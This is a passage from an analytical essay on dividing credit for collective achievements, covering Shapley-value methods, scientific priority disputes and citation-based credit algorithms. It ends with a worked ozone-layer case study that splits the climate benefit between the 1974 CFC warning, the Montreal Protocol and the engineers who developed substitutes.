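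Algaba and van den Brink also point out that people who contribute nothing can affect the shares under Faigle and Kern's rule. Suppose that an achievement requires two people, who would normally each get half the credit. One of them then acquires a chain of eight followers who add nothing and can each join only after the one before. She now comes before the other essential person in nine of the ten allowed orders, and her share drops from a half to a tenth. A warner could therefore lose most of her credit because other people imitated her. Algaba and van den Brink describe a modified rule that removes such followers before dividing the credit.

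Lee and colleagues' 2026 method combines precedence constraints with weights. A higher weight makes a contributor more likely to join late, among the orders that the constraints allow. Suppose that F must come before B and that the engineers, E, can join at any point. With equal weights, E gets 46.7 units and B gets 33.3. Tripling E's weight raises E's share to 67 and lowers B's to 20. Cutting E's weight to a third of its original value lowers E's share to 27.9 and raises B's to 42.9, which puts B ahead. Lee and colleagues recommend varying one weight at a time, which they call "priority sweeping", to find out whose credit is stable. Here the engineers' share changes so much with their weight that any single figure for it would be unreliable.

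They also suggest changing the precedence constraints one at a time. In a test with 12 personal characteristics used to predict income, most changes made little difference, but a few had a much larger effect. Some changes should affect the results. If two people claim the same discovery, Lee and colleagues expect very different shares depending on whether they worked independently and, if not, who influenced whom. An evaluator should check this history before calculating anything.

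### What the coalition values hold fixed

Dividing credit among F, B and E requires seven coalition values, one for every group of one or more people. Ten contributors require 1,023, whereas the but-for rule needs only eleven. Only the value for the whole group describes something that happened. Software can approximate the Shapley value by sampling joining orders, but this saves only computing time, because somebody still has to estimate what each sampled group would have done.

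Errors in these estimates affect everyone's share. If E and F would have averted 60 units without B, instead of 40, B's share falls from 18.3 to 11.7, and F and E gain 3.3 each. Disagreement about how much the engineers could have done with a warning but no organised field therefore mainly affects B's credit.

The meaning of "F alone" is also unclear. The table in the invented case assumes that F gives her warning and nobody responds, so no harm is averted. But a warning is an attempt to get other people to respond. Suppose that after a warning, but not otherwise, universities would have started courses if B had not, and other engineers would have built a weaker remedy if E had not. F alone might then avert 30 units, F and B 60, and F and E 70, while the groups without F avert the same as before. The Shapley shares become 53.3 for F, 13.3 for B and 23.3 for E. F now gets more than twice as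 much as the engineers, although all three did the same work and together averted the same 90 units.

Baier and colleagues' work on responsibility for avoidable outcomes offers a precise way to describe this choice. Suppose that F stays silent, that the engineers can't start without a warning, and that a disaster follows. Under *forward responsibility*, a group counts as responsible if it could have guaranteed a different outcome whatever everyone else did. F could not have done so alone, since the engineers might have ignored her, but F and the engineers together could have. The Shapley value then divides the responsibility equally between them. *Causal backward responsibility* holds everyone else's plans fixed, so F's share depends on how the engineers would have responded to a warning. If they would have acted on it, F alone could have prevented the disaster and bears all the responsibility.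 If they would have ignored it, she could have prevented the disaster only together with them, and each bears half.

Friedenberg and Halpern deal with a similar problem by asking how hard it would have been for people to work together. A hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do, and the fish die out. None of them could have changed much alone, so judging them one at a time gives each almost no blame. Friedenberg and Halpern first measure the blame of every possible group by how far it could have reduced the chance of the bad outcome, with a discount for how hard it would have been to coordinate. The whole group has little blame if the fishermen speak a hundred different languages, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing. The Shapley value is then used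 to divide the whole group's blame among the fishermen.

Their worked example is a committee of seven that fails to pass a bill because it gets only two of the four votes it needs. Every member wants the bill to pass, but some would rather not be seen voting for it. The table gives the blame of the whole committee and of one member who voted no, under different assumptions. In the basic case, this member believes that each of the others has a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believes that every member who applies pressure will raise everyone's chance by five percentage points at a cost of 100, and that changing her own vote would cost her 2,000.

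| What the member believes | Committee's blame | Her blame |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her vote costs only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds only three points per member | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Each of the others has only a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |

When pressure is less effective, the committee's total blame falls but hers rises slightly, because her own vote matters more if she can't easily persuade the others. The vote is the same in all four rows. As with the degree of blame, the evaluator has to choose whose beliefs to use, so two careful evaluators can apply the same formula to the same vote and reach different shares.

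Friedenberg and Halpern report that Ferey and Dehez applied the formula in 2016 to legal cases in which several people harm someone in turn and the damage each does depends on what the earlier ones did. The resulting shares fitted some earlier court decisions well. Courts sometimes also make each wrongdoer liable for the full damage, so the victim can recover everything from any one of them who is able to pay. That person can then try to recover part of the money from the others. The victim's claim resembles but-for credit, since each wrongdoer answers for the whole amount. The shares matter only when the wrongdoers divide the bill among themselves.

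## Giving credit to whoever was first

The priority convention credits whoever published a finding first. Applying it requires only publication dates, whereas the Shapley value requires estimates of events that never happened. A rival who published later gets no credit, whether the gap was a week or twenty years.

### Why scientists fight over priority

In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), Merton asked why scientists have quarrelled so bitterly over who was first. He thought vanity was a poor explanation, because people with nothing to gain often joined in. When the young Michael Faraday was suspected of taking an idea from William Wollaston, Wollaston's friends pressed the charge, but Wollaston did not. Merton argued that scientists give a finding away when they publish it, since anyone may then use it without paying. Recognition from others is the only property the discoverer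 keeps, and anyone who withholds it takes that property away. On this view, Wollaston's friends were defending a rule that protected every scientist.

Isaac Newton worked out calculus in 1665 and 1666 but showed it to few people. Gottfried Leibniz developed his own version about ten years later and was the first to publish, in 1684. Newton did not publish a full account until two decades after that. When one of Newton's supporters accused Leibniz of plagiarism, Leibniz appealed to the Royal Society, whose president was Newton. The society's committee sided with Newton in a report that Newton had largely written, and he then reviewed it anonymously in the society's journal. Historians now think the two men worked independently.

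The date of publication is a better basis for crediting a warning than the date of discovery, because nobody else can act on a danger its discoverer has kept quiet about.

### First to do what?

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn used the discovery of oxygen to show that we can't tell from dates who was first until we decide what counts as discovering it.

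| Chemist | What he did | What he thought the gas was |
|---|---|---|
| Carl Scheele | Prepared it in the early 1770s but published only in 1777 | "Fire air", the part of the air that supports burning |
| Joseph Priestley | Collected it in 1774 and published in 1775 | Ordinary air with less phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off |
| Antoine Lavoisier | Studied it from 1775 to 1777 | A distinct gas that makes up part of the atmosphere |

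Scheele was probably the first to isolate oxygen, Priestley was the first to publish, and Lavoisier was the first to say roughly what the gas was. Kuhn thought that neither Priestley nor Lavoisier had a secure claim to the discovery. Priestley's samples were impure, and if holding impure oxygen counts as discovering it, then so does bottling ordinary air. Lavoisier believed until his death that oxygen contained a "principle of acidity", an idea chemists abandoned only after 1810. If discovering oxygen means understanding it correctly, nobody did so in his lifetime. Kuhn concluded that discovering a new kind of thing means recognising both that it exists and what it is. That usually takes time and more than one person, so there may be no exact date of discovery.

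The same problem arises with dangers. Suppose a chemist reports that an industrial gas is building up in the air but sees no harm in it, and F later works out that it is dangerous. Although the chemist detected the gas first, F was the first to frame the problem.

Different people predicted and observed Neptune. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its calculated path. John Couch Adams in Cambridge and Urbain Le Verrier in Paris each worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this. Adams left a prediction at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in October 1845 but did not publish it. Le Verrier published his in the summer of 1846 and then wrote to the Berlin Observatory. On 23 September, the day the letter arrived, Johann Galle found the planet within one degree of the predicted position.

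Galileo recorded Neptune as a star in 1612, and James Challis, who was searching from Cambridge with the help of Adams's calculations, recorded it twice in August 1846 without realising what it was. Galle was the first to see it and know that it was a planet, but most of the credit went to Le Verrier for telling him where to look. British astronomers then claimed a share for Adams based on his unpublished work. The Royal Society gave its highest award, the Copley Medal, to Le Verrier in 1846 and to Adams in 1848, but not to Galle.

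Galle and his assistant Heinrich d'Arrest needed less than an hour to find Neptune, because they could compare the sky with a newly printed star chart that Challis did not have. The chart came from a project that the Berlin Academy had started in the 1820s, dividing part of the sky among astronomers at different observatories. Setting up that project was a kind of field building, but the dispute over Neptune was about who had predicted the planet, so it left out the people who organised the charts.

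### Credit for the famous

In 1968 Merton coined the term *Matthew effect* for the tendency of well-known scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. It refers to a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. He relied heavily on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, some of whom complained that readers gave them the credit for papers they had written with junior colleagues. Merton later said Zuckerman should have been a co-author of his article.

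*Nobel and novice* (Huber and colleagues, 2022) shows how large the effect can be. Huber and colleagues asked researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, who was little known. When reviewers saw only Inoua's name, 65% recommended rejecting the paper. That share was 48% when they saw no name and 23% when they saw only Smith's.

A scientist's fame brings a paper less extra credit once other scientists have had time to judge the paper for themselves. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, counted citations to papers that biologists had published before winning a prestigious appointment. After the appointment, these papers gained only a few more citations than similar papers by other scientists, and only for a short time. The gain was larger when the quality of a paper was uncertain. The quality of an early warning is nearly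 always uncertain, so the warner's fame probably matters more than for an established result.

Fame also changes what a warning achieves. If officials ignore F and act when a laureate repeats her warning, the laureate has helped cause that action, but it is a mistake to conclude that the laureate also had the idea.

Names are another unreliable guide to who was first. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed *Stigler's law of eponymy*, which holds that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He credited the idea to Merton so that the law would apply to itself. The Gaussian distribution, for example, is named after Carl Friedrich Gauss, but Abraham de Moivre published the curve in 1733, 44 years before Gauss was born. Stigler argued that scientists choose names long after a discovery, or at a distance from it, and usually want to honour someone's general merit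 rather than record who did what.

"No discovery" is an exaggeration, and the evidence for it is a collection of striking examples, which has the same weakness as the old lists of multiple discoveries. Even the idea of multiple discovery has no clear originator, since Merton noted that scientists, historians, lawyers, engineers and others had repeatedly pointed it out over the previous century and a half. A historian who looks for the source of a warning by following the name attached to it may therefore stop at the person who popularized it.

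### Ideas that everyone uses and nobody cites

Merton also described *obliteration by incorporation*, in which an idea becomes so widely accepted that people stop citing its source and eventually forget it had one. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024) measured something close to this in *Hidden citations obscure true impact in science*. They used machine learning to search the full text of papers for passages that clearly credit a discovery without citing the paper that reported it. For influential discoveries, these hidden citations outnumbered the ordinary ones. They also found that the more scientists discuss a discovery, the more of its credit a count of references misses.

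Problem framing is especially likely to disappear in this way. Suppose 20 papers build on F's warning in the first year and 18 of them cite her. Ten years later, 1,000 papers a year start from the assumption that the chemical is dangerous, and 5% of them cite her. Her yearly citations have nearly tripled, from 18 to 50, while the number of papers that depend on her idea has grown fiftyfold.

A warning may stay linked to its author for longer if it fails to persuade people, because critics have to name the person they are disputing. Once everybody agrees, the danger looks obvious, and it is hard to remember that someone had to point it out. Engineers are less easily forgotten, since a device leaves patents, contracts and a manufacturer's name.

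### Inferring credit from citations

*Collective credit allocation in science* (Shen and Barabási, 2014) presents an algorithm meant to estimate how much credit scientists informally give each co-author of a paper. It does not use the order of the names, but relies on the assumption that scientists who cite a paper will also cite other work by the co-author they associate with it.

The calculation starts by collecting every later paper that cites the target paper, and listing everything else that those papers cite. Each item on the list gets a weight, *s*, equal to the number of times it appears alongside the target. The target itself is on the list, with a weight equal to its own citation count. Each item then divides one unit of credit equally among its authors, including any who did not work on the target. If *A*(*i*, *j*) is the part of item *j* that goes to author *i*, then

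credit of author *i* = sum over all items *j* of *A*(*i*, *j*) × *s*(*j*).

Finally, the totals of the target's authors are scaled so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose F and B wrote the warning together. F then published more papers about the danger, while B stopped publishing and ran training courses. Five later papers cite the warning, and they cite F's own papers five times in total. The warning has a weight of 5, which gives each woman 2.5. F's own papers give her 5 more, for a total of 7.5, so she gets 75% of the credit for the warning and B gets 25%. Shen and Barabási report the same shares for a similar case. If the later papers had cited F's own work 15 times, B's share would have been 12.5%. B's part in writing the warning is the same in either case, but she loses credit for it because she spent the following years building the field.

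Shen and Barabási tested the method on 63 multi-author papers that had led to Nobel prizes in physics, chemistry or medicine. In 51 of them, or 81%, the laureates had the largest shares of the credit. Albert Fert, for instance, was the third of nine authors on his prize-winning paper, but the method gives him 24% of the credit and none of the others more than 12%.

This is impressive for a method that uses no information about the science, but it shows only that citations agree with prize committees, and both may reflect the same reputations. Shen and Barabási say that the method captures perceived contribution, not actual contribution. For the 1968 paper that announced the discovery of pulsars, it gives the largest share of credit, 25%, to Antony Hewish, who won the Nobel prize. Jocelyn Bell, a student, was the first to notice the signal, but the citations don't record this, and the method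 gives her 18.9%, slightly less than the third author.

One of the method's failures involves Steven Chu, who shared the 1997 physics prize for work that included a 1985 paper on cooling atoms with lasers. The method gives him 24% of the credit for that paper and his co-author Arthur Ashkin 40%. Ashkin had already published several important papers on trapping particles with light, which made the experiment possible, and later scientists kept citing them alongside the 1985 paper. If the calculation counts only papers published after 1985, Chu gets more credit than Ashkin. Whether Ashkin's 40% is a mistake depends on whether credit for a result should include the groundwork. Ashkin won a Nobel prize in 2018 for a related invention, optical tweezers.

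A prize also changes later citations. Shen and Barabási compared laureates' shares of credit in the three years before their awards with their shares in the three years after, and found that most had gained on their co-authors. A committee that relied on recent citations would therefore be partly measuring the effects of earlier prizes.

The method can also compare people who never worked together, such as the six physicists who published the theory behind the Higgs boson in 1964. François Englert and Robert Brout published first but did not say explicitly that the theory implied a new particle. Peter Higgs did so soon afterwards, and Gerald Guralnik, Carl Hagen and Tom Kibble published their version a month later. In 2010 the American Physical Society gave all six an equal share of a prize. In 2013, after Brout had died, the Nobel committee, which can name at most three people, chose Higgs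 and Englert. Based on citations, Higgs ranks first, Kibble second and Englert third. As with oxygen, part of the disagreement is over whether the discovery was the theory, which Englert and Brout published first, or the particle, which Higgs was the first to predict explicitly.

### The Yang–Mills proof

All these methods depend on later authors saying whose work they used. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof, written by AI, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) recounts that Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954. Proving existence is half of a mathematical problem that carries a million-dollar prize, and Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*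 is the problem's official description.

OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five experts, including Jaffe. In early November the committee was still checking that the definitions in the computer-readable version matched the standard ones. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but people have to judge whether it proves the theorem announced. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

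The committee also concluded that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". Its statement did not name that work, so outsiders can't tell from it how much of the achievement belongs to others. The complaint is compatible with accepting the proof, since OpenAI can have priority for the theorem even if other people have priority for the ideas behind it. Proof-checking software can't settle the question of credit, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whom it cites. If later papers cite only the new proof, a method like Shen and Barabási's will reproduce the omission.

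The committee had held back the material while it reviewed whether the proof was correct and fairly attributed, and many people objected. On 25 November it released everything it still had, marked as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues still favour a short, fixed delay, so that readers get a proof together with an account of what it establishes, but they think physicists should agree on such a policy openly. Their argument is reasonable, since a missing credit is probably easier to correct before other people start citing the work. A delay could also affect priority, because the committee had received several other submissions on Yang–Mills theory, and their authors were free to publish at any time.

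A dispute over unpublished work arose in September after an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, and about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for such work. A rule based on publication dates does not protect people who have not published, even if they did much of the work.

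### Why field builders are never first

A publication date is good evidence of who first made a particular claim publicly, since anyone can check it and people can't revise it in hindsight. A dated warning proves that its author spoke before the damage was visible, which helps in judging foresight.

Priority is much weaker evidence of how far the warning reduced the risk. Suppose a historian finds that another chemist published F's warning ten years before she did, in a journal that nobody read. Priority passes to him, but F's but-for credit is still 70 units because his paper changed nothing. Priority also doesn't help compare different kinds of work. F gets credit for the warning and the engineers for the remedy, but being first doesn't determine how much of the 90 units belongs to either.

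B gets nothing, although her but-for credit is 50 units and her Shapley share is 18.3. Giving all the credit to the first person makes some sense for a finding, because a second announcement usually adds much less than the first, but training is different. If a remedy needs forty engineers and B has trained twenty, someone who trains the other twenty contributes as much as she did, and it hardly matters who started. When B's students publish, they become the authors, and Shen and Barabási acknowledge that their method does not directly count mentoring.

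If a judge included field builders by recording who founded the first organisation or taught the first course, the founder of a group that achieved little would get more credit than the person who later made it effective or built a better one.

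## Ozone: the 1974 warning, the treaty and the substitutes

Protecting the ozone layer is one of the few achievements for which researchers have estimated both what would have happened without the warning and what would have happened without the treaty that followed. This means we can apply the rules to real figures.

### From the warning to the phase-out

In the early 1970s Molina was a postdoctoral researcher in Rowland's laboratory in California, and the two asked what happens to CFCs in the air. Manufacturers liked these gases because they hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland calculated that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere over several decades, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and free their chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a small amount does a lot of damage. They predicted that the ozone layer would lose 7–13% of its ozone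 if production stayed at the 1974 level.

Their paper drew little response from governments or the public when it came out in June 1974, according to Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021) in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*. That changed after the two men presented their findings at a chemistry conference later that year and called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hairspray. Many North Americans stopped buying those sprays, and the United States, Canada and a few European countries banned or discouraged them. Substitutes such as roll-on deodorants and pump-action sprays were cheap.

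Velders, Andersen and colleagues (2007) report in *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* that world production of CFCs fell from about 910,000 tonnes in 1974 to 850,000 in 1979. Production then rose to about 1.17 million tonnes in 1987 because Europe and Asia kept using CFC sprays and industry used more CFCs in refrigerators, foams and solvents. Dugoua (2023) recounts in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a freeze on non-spray uses in 1980, but American industry blocked it.

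In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station had dropped to nearly half its level in the early 1970s. Nobody had predicted a loss on that scale. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1995), which awards the Nobel prize in chemistry, says negotiations over CFCs lacked real urgency until then. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998. Chemists had already proposed an explanation for the ozone hole, but they did not firmly tie it to CFCs until March 1988, six months after the signing. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban, and within a decade of the treaty production had fallen by more than 80%.

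### Who else could have given the warning?

Several people already had parts of the 1974 argument. James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, had built an instrument sensitive enough to detect traces of CFCs, and in 1973 he showed that nearly all the CFCs ever made were still in the air. At a conference several months before Molina and Rowland finished their study, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had described how chlorine destroys ozone, but they had in mind chlorine from volcanoes and the space shuttle, not from spray cans.

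The two standard accounts differ on how these pieces came together. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says that Molina and Rowland based their conclusions on Lovelock's work and on Stolarski and Cicerone's. Physics Today's *Nobel Chemistry Prize Gives a Stratospheric Boost to Atmospheric Scientists* (1995) says they learned of Stolarski and Cicerone's chlorine work from the chemist Harold Johnston, only after completing their own. Stolarski and Cicerone deserve part of the credit for the warning if the Academy is right, because it would have come later without them. If Physics Today is right, they independently discovered half the argument, and the chlorine chemistry would have been available without Molina and Rowland. The second account is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and names the person who passed on the news.

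Stolarski and Cicerone have priority for the chlorine reaction, and Molina and Rowland have it for the danger from CFCs. Someone else would probably have connected CFCs to the chlorine reaction before long. Lovelock had published his measurements and the reaction was known, so the only step left was to ask where the CFCs went. Wentworth's test also suggests this, because Lovelock's instrument was new. It is less clear that the next chemist would have called publicly for a ban, and people responded more to that call than to the paper.

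The ozone hole also had more than one observer. Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, was the first to report the unusually low ozone. He recorded it at Syowa Station in Antarctica in the spring of 1982 and presented his readings at a conference in Greece in 1984, the year before Farman's paper. His measurements covered only about a year, too short a period to show that ozone was falling. Farman's team had records going back to the 1950s, so it was able to report the decline first, and it suggested that chlorine was responsible. Because the hole kept deepening every spring, somebody would have recognised it within a few years even if both stations had been closed. Farman's team therefore deserves credit for speeding up the discovery by only a short period, although even a short delay could have been harmful while production was rising.

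In 1995 Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel prize in chemistry with Paul Crutzen, who had shown in 1970 that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone. In its announcement the Academy also praised Lovelock, Stolarski, Cicerone and Farman, as well as Susan Solomon and James Anderson, who helped to explain the ozone hole, but none of them shared the prize. Johnston (1996), in *Three Chemistry Laureates Have Made Pioneering Contributions To Knowledge*, congratulated the winners on behalf of the many other scientists who had contributed measurements and theory. The prize was for atmospheric chemistry, so the diplomats who negotiated the treaty and the engineers who replaced CFCs were never candidates. It is good evidence of who made the discoveries, but weak evidence of how soon others would have made them. If anything, the Academy's list of other contributors makes the winners look more replaceable.

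The field builders are harder to name. Johnston had warned in 1971 that a planned fleet of supersonic aircraft could damage the ozone layer, and the argument over his and Crutzen's work led to intensive research on the atmosphere. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) began organising work on the problem in 1975. According to Physics Today, a large community of atmospheric scientists was ready to explain Farman's paper when it appeared. Part of this field existed before anybody had warned about CFCs, because concern about supersonic aircraft had brought people into it. A precedence constraint that put the 1974 warning before all the field building would therefore be historically inaccurate.

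### Dividing the climate benefit

Velders and colleagues estimated how much warming CFCs and the other gases the treaty restricts would have caused by 2010 if events had gone differently. They measured this as *radiative forcing*, the change since 1750 in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. Carbon dioxide's forcing in 2010 was about 1.8 watts per square metre.

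| World | Assumed growth | Forcing in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The treaty restricts production | 0.32 |
| A warning but no treaty | All the gases grow by 2–3% a year from 1987 | 0.60–0.65 |
| No warning | The two main CFCs grow by 3–7% a year from 1975, and the other gases by 3% from 1987 | 0.8–1.6 |

To divide the credit, we assume that there would have been no treaty without the warning, and we pair low estimates with low and high with high. The warning includes the boycotts and spray-can bans it prompted. Without the treaty, forcing would have been 0.60 or 0.65 instead of 0.32. Without the warning or the treaty, it would have been 0.8 or 1.6.

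| | Low estimates | High estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction from the warning without a treaty | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Reduction from the warning and the treaty | 0.48 | 1.28 |
| But-for credit of the warning | 0.48 | 1.28 |
| But-for credit of the treaty | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Shapley share of the warning | 0.34 (71%) | 1.115 (87%) |
| Shapley share of the treaty | 0.14 (29%) | 0.165 (13%) |

Each Shapley share is the average of what a contribution adds across the two possible orders. On the low estimates, if the warning is counted first, it adds 0.20 and the treaty adds 0.28. If the treaty is counted first, it adds nothing, and the warning then adds all 0.48. The warning's share is therefore 0.34.

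The range from 71% to 87% understates the uncertainty, because each pair of estimates combines different growth rates. The low estimates assume 3% growth without the warning but only 2% without the treaty. If growth had been 3% in both scenarios, the figures to compare would be 0.8 and 0.65, and the warning's share would fall to 66%. The high estimates assume 7% growth without the warning and 3% without the treaty. At 7% a year, production of the main CFCs would have been more than ten times as high in 2010 as in 1975. Most of the warning's credit in the high estimates therefore comes from assuming that it permanently slowed the industry's growth. Velders and colleagues chose 3% for the scenario without a treaty partly because mature markets such as refrigeration tend to grow no faster than the economy. Those markets would presumably have matured without a warning too, which makes 7% growth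 until 2010 hard to believe. Velders and colleagues advise caution about the no-warning estimates and are more confident that the treaty roughly halved the forcing from these gases.

The warning's share includes credit for the early cuts, which consumers, legislators and the makers of pump sprays carried out. If we count these early actors as a separate contributor, and assume that the treaty would have achieved as much without their cuts, then every part of the reduction needed the warning and exactly one other contributor, either the early actors or the treaty. Molina and Rowland therefore get half of the total on both the low and the high estimates. The early actors get 21% on the low estimate and 37% on the high, while the treaty's share stays at 29% and 13%. The 50% is less sensitive to growth rates than any other share here, but it still depends on the assumption that nobody else would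 have warned.

These figures measure a climate benefit, but the warning was mainly about ozone. The treaty's share would probably be larger if the figures measured the benefit to ozone instead. CFCs account for a larger share of the warming from these gases than of the ozone damage, because other gases, such as the halons used in fire extinguishers, also do a lot of harm to ozone. The early actions cut only CFCs, while the treaty and its amendments also restricted the other gases.

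Velders and colleagues' figures also leave out two side effects. Ozone loss cools the planet slightly, which offsets about a fifth of the warming from the ozone-destroying gases, and some of the substitutes are greenhouse gases themselves. Allowing for both reduces the treaty's but-for credit from 0.28–0.33 watts to 0.20–0.25. The percentages would hardly change if the warning's credit fell in the same proportion.

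### If the warning had come a few years later

Everything above assumes that without Molina and Rowland, nobody would have given the warning until at least 2010. The work of Lovelock, Stolarski and Cicerone makes that unlikely. Suppose instead that another chemist had given the same warning in 1979, people had responded in the same way, and the ozone hole had still led to a treaty in 1987. The 1974 warning would then get but-for credit only for avoiding the harm from starting the early cuts five years late.

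That harm is fairly small. If CFC production had grown by 3–7% a year between 1974 and 1979 instead of falling, factories would have made roughly 0.6 to 1.2 million tonnes more, or 8 to 16 months of output at the 1974 rate. Production would also have stayed somewhat higher until the treaty. By a rough calculation, the extra forcing in 2010 would have been a few hundredths of a watt per square metre, compared with 0.48 or 1.28 if nobody had given the warning.

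The treaty would now get more credit than Molina and Rowland. Its but-for credit would still be about 0.3 watts, because production would have kept growing after a late warning without a treaty. Since the treaty would have happened without Molina and Rowland, they would no longer get half of its benefit under the Shapley value, and their share would drop from at least two thirds to perhaps a tenth.

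This estimate may give the 1974 warning too little credit. Chemists could explain the ozone hole quickly because they had spent a decade studying chlorine in the stratosphere. If the warning had come five years later, they would have had half as long. If that had delayed both the explanation and the treaty, the warning would deserve credit for preventing that delay too. The next chemist might also have published the finding without warning the public. Even a one-in-ten chance that nobody would have acted until 2010 adds 0.05 to 0.13 watts to the expected credit, which is more than the effect of the five-year delay.

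Even without any chemist's warning, though, the ozone hole would probably have prompted some action before 2010. The climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan showed in 1975 that CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so he could have provided a separate warning about their effect on the climate. Velders and colleagues point out that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would almost certainly have covered these gases if the Montreal Protocol had not. They expect this would have been slower and more expensive, since Kyoto took effect only in 2005 and industry would by then have depended on CFCs even more. Starting that late, Kyoto could also have done little to reduce the forcing in 2010.

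### Would countries have cut CFCs anyway?

Some economists think the treaty mostly recorded what governments were already willing to do. No world government can enforce a treaty, so in game theory it has to be in each member's interest. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett showed, in a simple model, that large groups of countries sign such treaties only when cutting pollution is cheap, and that most of them would then have cut it anyway.

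Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested whether countries' cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s fit a theory in which each country does what is best for itself, given what the others are doing. The theory predicts that cuts will rise in nearly a straight line with national income, and they found this pattern after allowing for differences between countries, such as political and civil freedom. An earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994), suggested that the treaty "may be more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". Murdoch and Sandler did not find the same behaviour under a European agreement on sulphur emissions, so the test can distinguish between at least some treaties.

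The result depends on the data. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that many of the emission figures were estimates that the compiling organisation had used to fill gaps, apparently in a way that made cuts look more closely related to income than they were. When he repeated the analysis with the figures that countries had reported to UNEP, the linear relationship disappeared. Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* that governments had acted on the figures then available, so those were the right ones to use. They added that the UNEP data could mislead because large producers probably stockpiled CFCs before switching to substitutes.

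Their first reply would be good if governments had been looking at those estimates when they decided how much to cut. But it doesn't help establish how much they actually cut, which is what matters for credit. A straight line would be weak evidence even with perfect data, since rich countries might also make larger cuts because they agreed to in a negotiation, and that would produce a similar pattern.

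The argument that the United States would have acted alone is stronger. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes that unilateral action was worthwhile for some countries, including the United States. In 1987 the EPA estimated that the benefits of cutting CFCs, mainly from avoided cancers, far exceeded the cost to industry. But the United States could not have protected the ozone layer by itself while other countries' production grew. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Swanson and Mason (2002) compared expected emissions with and without cooperation in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* and concluded that the treaty had a real effect.

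Murdoch and Sandler's argument applies to the first cuts at most. In 1987 governments agreed to halve production, and industry lobbied successfully against a full ban. The ban came in later amendments, outside the period Murdoch and Sandler studied. More recent evidence also suggests that the treaty still restrains some manufacturers. Emissions of one of the main CFCs rose by about 30% between the early and mid-2010s, and Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, say that only new production in violation of the treaty can explain the rise. If some manufacturers still found CFCs worth making illegally after 25 years of work on substitutes, others would probably have kept making them without a ban.

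If countries would have cut CFCs voluntarily, the treaty's credit should go to the warnings, because governments would have had no reason to make the cuts unless someone had told them that CFCs threatened the ozone layer.

### What the engineers added

The calculation from Velders and colleagues' figures does not count engineers separately. Including them requires knowing how much of the phase-out depended on new technology, and whether engineers would have developed it without the treaty.

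Dugoua studied the second question by counting American patents that mentioned any of 14 molecules industry regarded as the best candidates to replace CFCs. Patents could have increased after 1987 for reasons unrelated to the treaty, so she compared the substitutes with 28 other industrial chemicals that have no connection to ozone. She chose these from a list of hazardous air pollutants because their patent counts had followed the trend most similar to that of the substitutes before the treaty. She also used software to compare the topics of the patents, so that a boom in one branch of industry would not look like an effect of the treaty.

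Before the treaty, about 5.4 patents a year mentioned the average substitute. From 1988 to 1992, the number was about 21 a year higher than the comparison chemicals would have predicted, an increase of almost 400%. Dugoua (2021), an earlier version of the study, gives the same figure for patents, as does the manuscript from June 2023, three days before a journal accepted it. The study appeared in print as Dugoua (2025). The increase for scientific articles was 500% in the 2021 summary and 576% in the 2023 results.

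The 400% figure is an average across molecules, and it probably exaggerates the growth in inventive work because about 40% of the patents mention more than one molecule and so are counted more than once. Adding up the increases for the 14 substitutes gives 294 extra patents a year. Dugoua also counted each patent only once and compared the total with a weighted mix of other chemicals whose patent counts had followed the same path before the treaty. This method gives 84 extra patents a year, an increase of about 135%, which is still large and is the better figure for the field as a whole.

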